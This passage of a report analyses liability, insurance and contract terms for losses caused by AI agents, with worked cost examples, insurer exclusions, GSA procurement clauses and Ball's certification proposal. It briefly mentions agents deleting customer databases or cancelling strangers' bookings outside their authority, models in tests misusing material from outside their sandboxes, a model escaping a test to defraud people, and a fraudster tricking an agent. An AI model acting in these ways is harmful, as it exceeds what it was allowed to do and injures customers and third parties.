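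| E&O | Clients' and others' financial loss from faulty services or software | An "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley | The agent cancels strangers' hotel rooms |
| D&O | Claims against executives | The same Berkley exclusion | Shareholders sue over an agent's failure |
| Cyber | Hacking and data breaches | Insurers are reconsidering their definitions | The agent deletes a customer database |

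The ISO forms matter less for many agent failures than the publicity about them suggests, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial loss. The travel company's general liability policy wouldn't have covered the cancelled bookings anyway. An exclusion in its E&O policy would matter more. Berkley's E&O exclusion removes cover for the use or development of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

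BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that companies are debating whether an autonomous system fits the usual definition of an attacker. If a cyber policy pays only when an intruder gains unauthorised access, it may not pay when the company's own agent deletes data using a valid password.

It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, and adds that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions during the year. But approval only permits an insurer to use an exclusion. In July Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In the same article, the lawyer Alana McMullin expected rapid adoption but thought competition might hold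 some insurers back. The broker Gallagher, in *What construction companies should know*, says that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies.

A deployer should read the endorsements, the pages that amend the main policy, at every renewal. It should also check whether the policy covers its indemnity to the provider. Liability policies commonly exclude debts a company owes only because it agreed to them in a contract, although general liability policies often still cover such debts when they arise from injuries. The travel company could therefore be covered if the hotel guests sued it directly but not if Anthropic demanded repayment of the same $2.4 million.

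### Policies that cover AI errors

A small market for explicit cover is also developing. CSIS gives three examples:

- CFC, a specialist insurer, added AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.
- Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages, after evaluating the tool itself.
- Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI, and make the answers a condition of cover.

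The limits of these specialist products reach $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would be enough for the travel company's $4.1 million loss, but not for providers, whose litigation exposure runs into the billions. For deployers, price and conditions may be bigger obstacles than the limit.

A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy such a policy voluntarily. Before administrative costs, full cover for the start-up's $4 million risk would cost $80,000 a year. Without insurance, the start-up expects to lose only $10,000 a year, so $70,000 of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. It may have to buy cover anyway because, as CSIS points out, business customers routinely refuse suppliers who can't prove they are insured.

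### When an insurer makes its customer more careful

Once the start-up is insured, its incentive to add the $20,000 approval step depends on whether the insurer can confirm that the step is in place. If it can, the insurer can cut the premium from $80,000 to $40,000, and the start-up will add the step. If it can't, the premium stays the same and the step saves the start-up nothing. The start-up then has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, when the step would have saved it $5,000.

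In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance can likewise lead to the right level of care or to none at all. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can also undesirably keep some companies with few assets out of a market.

Insurers can encourage care by pricing each customer's risk separately, making customers pay part of each loss, monitoring them, requiring safety practices and refusing cover (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). They can also fund safety research. LawAI, a legal research institute, cites insurers' work on car headlights, which paid for itself by making claims smaller and more predictable.

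For agents, these methods should work best on fixed technical limits. An insurer can check the agent's settings for a $200 refund limit or a blocked database. Verifying that a reviewer reads each request before approving it would be much harder. Shavell makes a similar distinction between installing a safety device, which is easy to verify, and training staff well, which is not.

Insurers have less influence over providers. An insurer that pays the travel company's loss usually gets only the rights the travel company had against Anthropic, so the same disclaimer and liability cap apply. Insurers could still charge more to cover agents built on models with worse test results, which would give providers a commercial reason to improve their models. But they would need tests that reliably compare models on the tasks they insure.

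### One model at many insured companies

Insurance depends on most customers not having an accident in the same year, but a defect in one widely used model can cause losses for many of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers all 500 travel companies from the earlier example, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $4.1 million loss, and charges each $82,000.

| | Failures are unrelated | One defect affects every company |
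|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $41 million | $41 million |
| Most years | Around 10 failures | No failures |
| A very bad year | More than 20 failures, or over $82 million, less than once in 500 years | 500 failures, or $2.05 billion, once in 50 years |

The premiums cover the average cost in both cases. An insurer that holds $82 million can survive almost any year of unrelated failures, but it would need 25 times as much to survive the shared defect. Holding that much capital is expensive, so the insurer has to charge much more or offer less cover. Real failures probably fall somewhere between the two columns, because companies give their agents different instructions and access.

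CSIS considers this risk closer to terrorism or a pandemic than to ordinary accidents, and says no insurer has yet priced it credibly. An insurer could protect itself by capping its total payments for any one model's failure. A deployer should look for such a cap, which would reduce the payment just when the provider and the vendor were facing claims from everyone else.

### Whether insurers can do for AI what they did for fire and boilers

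Optimists about insurance rely mainly on history. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments turned its model codes into law. CSIS explains that insurers reinforced the codes by grading how strictly each community enforced them. Car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

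Sceptics point to cyber insurance, a more recent market for a software risk. According to LawAI, companies hid many attacks to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits, so insurers couldn't tell how often attacks happened or what they cost. Trout summarises other criticisms, including that insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged those customers to complete checklists or hide information.

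CSIS argues that cyber insurers' requirements largely determined companies' security practices while Congress failed to pass broad legislation. But it also says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers claimed about their security. Both can be true, since a requirement can change which security measures companies buy without showing whether those measures work.

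Insuring AI seems closer to cyber insurance than to fire insurance. Fires were common enough to provide loss data, and an inspector could return to the same building years later. An AI provider may replace its model within months, which makes last year's losses a poor guide to next year's. The strongest counterargument is that insurers could still set useful standards for deployers' access controls, which change more slowly than models do.

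Some of the obstacles may be fixable. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, licensed organisations to check companies' safeguards, and government support for catastrophic losses. AI Frontiers suggests asking insurers to estimate the cost of imagined AI disasters, as the US government's terrorism insurance programme asks them to do for attacks. Insurers would get practice in analysing large losses before any have occurred, although their estimates would still be guesses. However, a provider that expects government support after a disaster has less reason to prevent one.

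Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks insurance could improve safety most for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, because ordinary market pressure does least to prevent them. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for a few major developers, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The scheme would exclude pure captives, insurers owned by the single company they cover, because no outsider would check that company's precautions. Members of a mutual would share one another's losses and so have a reason to inspect one another's safety work, but they are also rivals with secrets to protect. Trout does not expect such a mutual to form unless governments require the insurance.

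## Changing the terms so that the better-placed party has a reason to act

A contract can move part of a loss to whichever party could have prevented it, so companies don't have to wait for compulsory insurance. Buyers can start from existing wording. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, offers model clauses that the Intellectual Property Owners Association published in July 2026. *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum*, which Lutz, Rubin and colleagues drafted with an American Bar Association (ABA) task force in 2024, is shorter and more demanding. Public buyers in Europe and the United States have their own clauses.

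The wording in this table is illustrative.

| Change | Possible wording | Who gains a reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cap | "For loss caused by an agent's action, Provider owes up to twice the last 12 months' fees. Payments to third parties count as direct damages." | Provider |
| Conditional indemnity | "Provider will pay third-party claims over an agent's action if Customer had the listed limits switched on." | Both |
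| Testing and model changes | "The model will make errors on no more than 1% of the agreed test set. Provider will give 30 days' notice of a new version, with access for testing." | Provider, then the deployer once it has the new version |
| Incident reports and logs | "Each party will report a serious agent failure within 72 hours and keep the logs for three years." | Both |
| Flow-down | "Vendor's customers may enforce Provider's warranties directly, with a separate cap for each." | Provider and vendor |
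| Insurance-backed warranty | "Vendor will hold a policy that expressly covers errors by AI agents and names Customer as an insured." | Vendor, if the insurer checks its precautions |

### A higher cap for agent errors

In the example of 500 travel companies, the provider could prevent an average of five failures a year by spending $2 million. The fix pays for itself if the provider would otherwise owe more than $400,000 per failure, which is about 1.7 times each company's yearly fee of $240,000. Doubling the usual cap to $480,000 would therefore make the fix worthwhile for the provider.

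That assumes customers recover the full cap every time. Let *F* be the yearly cost of the fix, *N* the number of deployers, *d* the reduction in each deployer's yearly chance of failure, and *s* the share of failures for which the customer recovers the full cap. The break-even cap is

*F* / (*N* × *d* × *s*).

| Deployers | Cap needed if every claim succeeds | Cap needed if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
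| 100 | $2 million (8.3 times fees) | $4 million (16.7 times) |
| 500 | $400,000 (1.7 times) | $800,000 (3.3 times) |
| 1,000 | $200,000 (0.8 times) | $400,000 (1.7 times) |

If the disclaimer defeats every claim, *s* is zero and no cap is high enough. Raising the cap therefore works only if the contract also includes a warranty.

Despite the usual objection, more protection wouldn't make deployers take less care in this example, because each company still bears any loss above the cap. Software that stops the agent after an unusual number of cancellations cuts the loss per failure from $4.1 million to $820,000. Both figures exceed a $480,000 cap, so the software saves the company $3.28 million per failure, the same as if the company had no right to recover anything. Once the provider's fix has reduced the yearly chance of failure to 1%, that saving is worth $32,800 a year, more than the software's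 annual cost of $10,000. The company would stop buying the software only if the cap rose above $3.1 million. Any cap between $400,000 and $3.1 million gives both parties a reason to act, provided valid claims succeed.

For small losses, however, a deployer that can recover every mistaken $5,000 refund has no financial reason to prevent one. A deductible would restore that reason by leaving the first part of each loss with the deployer.

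Prices would also rise. With the doubled cap, the provider would spend $2 million on the fix and pay $2.4 million for the five failures that still happen. If customers now recover nothing, these costs would add $8,800, or 3.7%, to each company's bill. A travel company would accept the increase because its expected loss would fall by $45,800. A company that uses the model for low-risk work would gain almost nothing and might leave.

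The provider could sell the higher cap as an option, which would keep the basic service affordable for small firms. But the deployers with the riskiest agents would be the most eager to buy it, so the provider would have to ask what each agent can access and price the option accordingly.

A defect shared by all 500 companies is harder to handle. If it hit them in the same week, the provider could owe $240 million, twice its yearly revenue from them, so it would probably ask for an overall limit on what it owes for any one defect. If the companies always fail together, the fix pays for itself only if that limit is at least $200 million. A lower limit would weaken the provider's incentive to prevent the failures that individual deployers are least able to fix.

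### What customers obtain when they negotiate

The best recent data come from Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report*. Common Paper publishes free standard contracts and can see what companies change before signing. According to the report, a cap of two times fees is still rare in cloud service agreements.

| Term | Earlier share | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General cap of one times fees | Not given | 96% |
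| Higher cap for some claims | 4.1% (2025) | 6.9% |
| Higher cap set at two times fees | 0.3% (2025) | 2.7% |
| No cap for some claims | 1.1% (2025) | 10.2% |
| Negotiated change to the AI terms | Under 4% (2024) | 20% |
| Ban on training AI with customer data | Under 1% (2024) | 14% |
| Vendor must hold insurance | 11% (2024) | 13% |

Even these higher caps would seldom help after an agent error. By default, Common Paper's contracts apply them to confidentiality, privacy and security, and indemnities. The uncapped claims tend to involve extreme conduct such as fraud and gross negligence.

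Many of the new AI terms also favour vendors. Some make the customer responsible for outputs on the theory that the customer controls how the AI behaves. That theory holds when the customer's careless instruction causes the problem, but not when the cause is a weakness in the model. Customers have had more success with training bans, which suggests that standard terms can change within two years if enough buyers ask for the same thing.

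The report covers 16,140 signed agreements from 2,223 companies, but these include non-disclosure and design-partner agreements. Common Paper doesn't say how many were cloud agreements, so the 2.7% could represent few contracts. The sample is also limited to software companies that chose Common Paper's template, and a bank negotiating directly with OpenAI or Anthropic may get quite different terms.

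### An indemnity that depends on safeguards

A provider could cover agent errors the way it covers copyright claims, by paying outsiders' claims only if the customer kept agreed safeguards on. For the travel companies, the safeguard could be the software that stops unusual cancellations. With it running, outsiders' claims fall from $2.4 million to $480,000 per failure. The provider would owe that smaller amount, which is just enough to justify the $2 million fix.

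The condition also strengthens the deployer's incentive. After the provider's fix, a company without the software would expect to lose $41,000 a year. With the software, it would bear only its own remaining loss of $340,000 per failure, or $3,400 a year. The software is therefore worth $37,600 a year to the company, compared with $32,800 without an indemnity.

The published buyer-side texts don't take this approach. Under the ABA addendum, the vendor is liable for losses from "reasonable and customary use", even if they result from "unpredictable behavior of the AI System's algorithms". The vendor also warrants that the system will not cause any harm, including economic loss, which no vendor could be sure of. If these terms worked as written, the travel company would recover its whole loss and have no financial reason to buy the $10,000 software. Lutz and colleagues intend the addendum for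 enterprise-scale purchases, so a small shop is unlikely to get it anyway.

Bridge and colleagues ask for less, since the provider's indemnity in their toolkit covers only intellectual property. But their customer's indemnity excludes losses to the extent that they arise from the provider's own breach. If the hotel guests sued the provider over an error that also breached a testing warranty, the travel company would have a good argument against reimbursing the provider for the guests' damages. A customer that can't get an indemnity for agent errors should at least ask for that exception.

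A conditional indemnity can fail if its conditions are vague, such as a duty of "appropriate oversight". The conditions should be settings that both parties can check, such as a cancellation limit. The contract should also reduce cover only to the extent that a missing safeguard contributed to the loss, so that an unrelated lapse does not leave the deployer without cover. The provider may still write conditions that few customers can meet, as Berry expects of Microsoft's copyright safeguards. The indemnity would then cover few of the losses that are supposed to give the provider a reason to act.

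### Promises about testing and model changes

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require the supplier to test a system before delivery against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. A public buyer can require some of the testing to take place in its own environment. The supplier must correct the system immediately if it later has reason to think the system no longer complies. The Commission describes the clauses as a working document, not its official position, and offers a lighter version for less risky systems. The IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a contributed opinion piece, describes them as a rapidly emerging standard for private contracts too.

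A threshold addresses the provider's objection that models are unpredictable, but the size of the test matters greatly. Suppose the provider promises that the model will misread no more than 1% of hotel notices, and the parties want less than a 5% chance of wrongly finding a breach when the true error rate is exactly 1%.

| Notices in the test | Errors that count as a breach | Chance of catching a model that misreads 2% |
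|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 or more | About 14% |
| 1,000 | 16 or more | About 85% |

With only 100 notices, a model with twice the promised error rate would usually pass. The toolkit sets out warranties on accuracy and hallucination, but the schedule that should define the tasks, test sets and methods is still a placeholder. Its automatic credits apply only to downtime. If the service misses an accuracy target for two periods in a row, the customer can end the contract and get a refund of prepaid fees, but has to bring a claim for anything more.

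A provider can also train a model to do well on a known test. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages contracts for US federal agencies, sought comments on a draft clause for large language models that would reduce this risk. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft let the government run unannounced tests for political bias using benchmarks it need not disclose beforehand. A contractor dismissed for failing would owe decommissioning costs, capped at a preset percentage of the contract's value. A travel company could similarly keep part of its test set secret and agree on a fixed payment for failure.

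The June draft also required 30 days' notice of planned material changes, including a new model. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that GSA then issued the clause ahead of formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure, which combines notice with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. A deployer that gets notice without access can't find out before the change whether its agent will still work.

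Bridge and colleagues go further and let the customer keep a chosen version for at least 12 months, followed by 90 days' notice before the provider withdraws it. Providers object to the cost of maintaining old versions, but a stronger objection is that old versions may be less safe. For example, a deployer that kept Mythos 5 for 12 months would have missed Anthropic's later models, which misused material from outside their sandboxes far less often in tests. The contract could let the customer delay an update but require the customer to bear any losses the update would have prevented.

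The toolkit's limit on refusals could cause a similar problem. A provider that tightens a filter after discovering an attack may refuse legitimate requests more often and so break its warranty. An exception for urgent security changes would avoid penalising the provider for acting quickly.

### What Anthropic changed for government buyers

Anthropic has already given some customers a promise about its models. Its 2025 terms for agencies buying through the reseller Carahsoft differ from its public terms in several ways:

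- Anthropic warrants that its services "have been developed and are intended to operate in accordance with" their model cards, the documents that describe each model.
- It warrants that the overall security of the services will not materially decrease.
- A change to the usage policy generally doesn't apply until the current order ends, unless the agency buys more services or the law requires the change.
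- The customer's indemnity doesn't apply to federal bodies that the law forbids from making open-ended promises to pay.

The model-card warranty is weaker than it appears. An agency would have to show that Anthropic developed the model differently from the card or intended it to operate differently, and a single bad answer would prove neither. Anthropic still disclaims accuracy and keeps the cap at 12 months' fees. Those fees are what Carahsoft pays Anthropic, which may be less than what the agency pays Carahsoft.

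The frozen usage policy would give a private deployer time to hire a reviewer or change its agent before a new rule could put it in breach, and Anthropic would give up little by agreeing to it. The removal of the indemnity is harder to copy because it rests on a law about public spending. Since the government later had a dispute with Anthropic, these terms are better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to sign than of what agencies can buy today.

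### Incident reports and logs

Together, the 500 travel companies would have about ten failures a year, far more than any one company would see. Sharing reports would let the provider find a common cause and warn the other companies. It would also give each deployer the information it needs to be the least-cost avoider.

Existing clauses focus mostly on attacks. Bridge and colleagues ask for notice within 24 hours of discovering an incident, with a fallback of 72 hours after the provider confirms it. Their definition of an incident covers prompt injection, stolen models and leaked data. It doesn't clearly cover an agent that cancels the wrong rooms when no attacker is involved, so a deployer should add harmful actions outside the agent's authority.

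GSA's June draft required the contractor to report to the contracting officer and the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, send daily updates after that, and preserve logs for 90 days. Ninety days may be long enough to investigate an intrusion, but an outsider could sue a year later. Under the European Commission's clauses, the supplier keeps the logs it controls for the whole contract and hands them over at the end. The buyer can also ask for live access. These terms would help a customer prove what the model did and which safeguards were on.

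Companies may hold back reports because a claimant could use them as evidence. The contract can keep a report confidential and state that it is not an admission of fault, though a court could still order its disclosure. A serious report could also get lost among many trivial ones, so the duty to report should start at a clear threshold, such as a loss above $10,000 or an action affecting someone outside the contract. Reporting would be a greater burden for small deployers relative to their size, so a provider that wants their reports should supply the logging tools.

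### Passing the promises through a vendor

These terms protect a deployer that buys from an application vendor only if the vendor passes them on. The toolkit requires the vendor to disclose which foundation model it uses and summarise the main restrictions on that model. The vendor has to describe its licence from the model's maker only as far as that licence permits. A deployer can use this information to check whether the maker's terms back the vendor's promises.

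Disclosure doesn't change who pays for a failure. In the earlier example, a vendor with 20 clients could owe them $1.2 million after a shared failure but recover only $240,000 from the provider. Capping the provider's liability at $60,000 per client would close that gap. The provider could then owe up to five times what the vendor pays it each year, so it would probably charge more or refuse. A large vendor might win this term but a start-up could not, so deployers that insist on it may end up buying from larger vendors.

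GSA's experience shows that even a very large buyer can find it hard to pass contract duties down to its contractors' suppliers. GSA released a draft clause in March 2026, after what *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (Burr & Forman, 2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". That draft made contractors answer for every AI supplier in the chain. The June draft matched duties more closely to what each company controls, with separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. But *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that the duties could reach companies outside the main contract. Pullin and colleagues add that some of these companies may not know they are supporting federal work.

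When GSA's clause conflicts with a provider's standard terms, the contractor has to bear the difference or give up the contract. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that the large suppliers Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had serious concerns, including about the possible exclusion of open-source AI. A buyer that demands too much from every supplier may lose access to some models, including ones that are cheaper or easier to inspect.

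### Warranties with an insurer behind them

A small vendor's warranty is worth more if an insurer will pay when the vendor can't. The ABA addendum requires the vendor to carry cyber insurance of at least $5 million per incident and $10 million a year, and to name the customer as an additional insured. For many agent errors, though, the customer would need the vendor to hold errors and omissions (E&O) cover. Common Paper found that the share of cloud agreements requiring E&O cover stayed flat at about 7%, while the share requiring cyber cover grew from 9% to 12% between 2024 and 2026.

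Suppose the vendor gives each of its 20 clients a $1 million warranty against wrongful cancellations, and each client has a 2% yearly chance of a loss at least that large. Insuring the warranties in full would cost the vendor $400,000 a year, a third of its revenue, before the insurer's own costs. If the vendor passed this on, each client's fee would rise from $60,000 to $80,000.

The premium gives the vendor a reason to improve its product. If the vendor installed the cancellation limit for every client, the loss from a failure would fall to $820,000 and the premium to $16,400 per client. If the provider then halved the chance of failure, the premium would fall to $8,200. But the insurer would lower the premium only if it checked the precautions and trusted the test results.

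A warranty backed by insurance can also fail if the policy excludes AI, shares its limit with other clients or lapses during the contract. A deployer should ask for the policy itself, because a certificate may not list the exclusions. It should also require notice before any cancellation. The cost of such cover could push small vendors out of the market, so demanding it makes more sense for an agent that can move money than for one that only drafts messages.

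### Trading tort protection for certified oversight

Private contracts can't make a provider pay for harm that no contract or law assigns to it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes changing the law in a way that would reduce developers' liability but subject their safety practices to outside inspection:

1. A legislature authorises a commission to license private standards bodies that are independent of the industry.
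2. A developer may opt in to certification by one of these bodies, which audits it every year.
3. A certified developer is protected from all tort liability for harm that results when others misuse its models.
4. It loses that protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body revokes it for breaking the standards.
5. The commission can withdraw a private body's licence, for example if the body ignores violations.

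Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose suppliers generally aren't liable when customers use them to commit crimes. Almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable, so the usual legal test of foreseeability would set few limits on a developer's liability. Ball also expects claimants to sue the richest company, regardless of who was most at fault. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target.

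The proposal is attractive mainly because an expert body with yearly access might be able to judge how carefully a provider trained its model, which a court can't easily do. The body could require a fix like the one for the travel companies before anyone is harmed.

However, a certified developer would have little legal reason to exceed the standard. If the standard omitted a worthwhile fix, the threat of misuse claims would no longer encourage the developer to make it. Standards bodies might also compete for developers by being lenient. Ball relies on the commission to prevent that, which would require it to notice weak standards in a field that changes quickly.

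The protection covers misuse and would not obviously apply to the cancelled hotel rooms, since nobody misused the travel company's agent. Ball also accepts that a developer should face liability if its own model escapes a test and defrauds people. But if a fraudster tricks the furniture shop's agent into debiting a stranger's account, the stranger could no longer sue a certified provider for ordinary negligence. If the fraudster couldn't be found, the shop would be the only realistic defendant. The shop could still bring contract claims against the provider, because the protection covers only tort, so an indemnity for agent errors would become more valuable to it.
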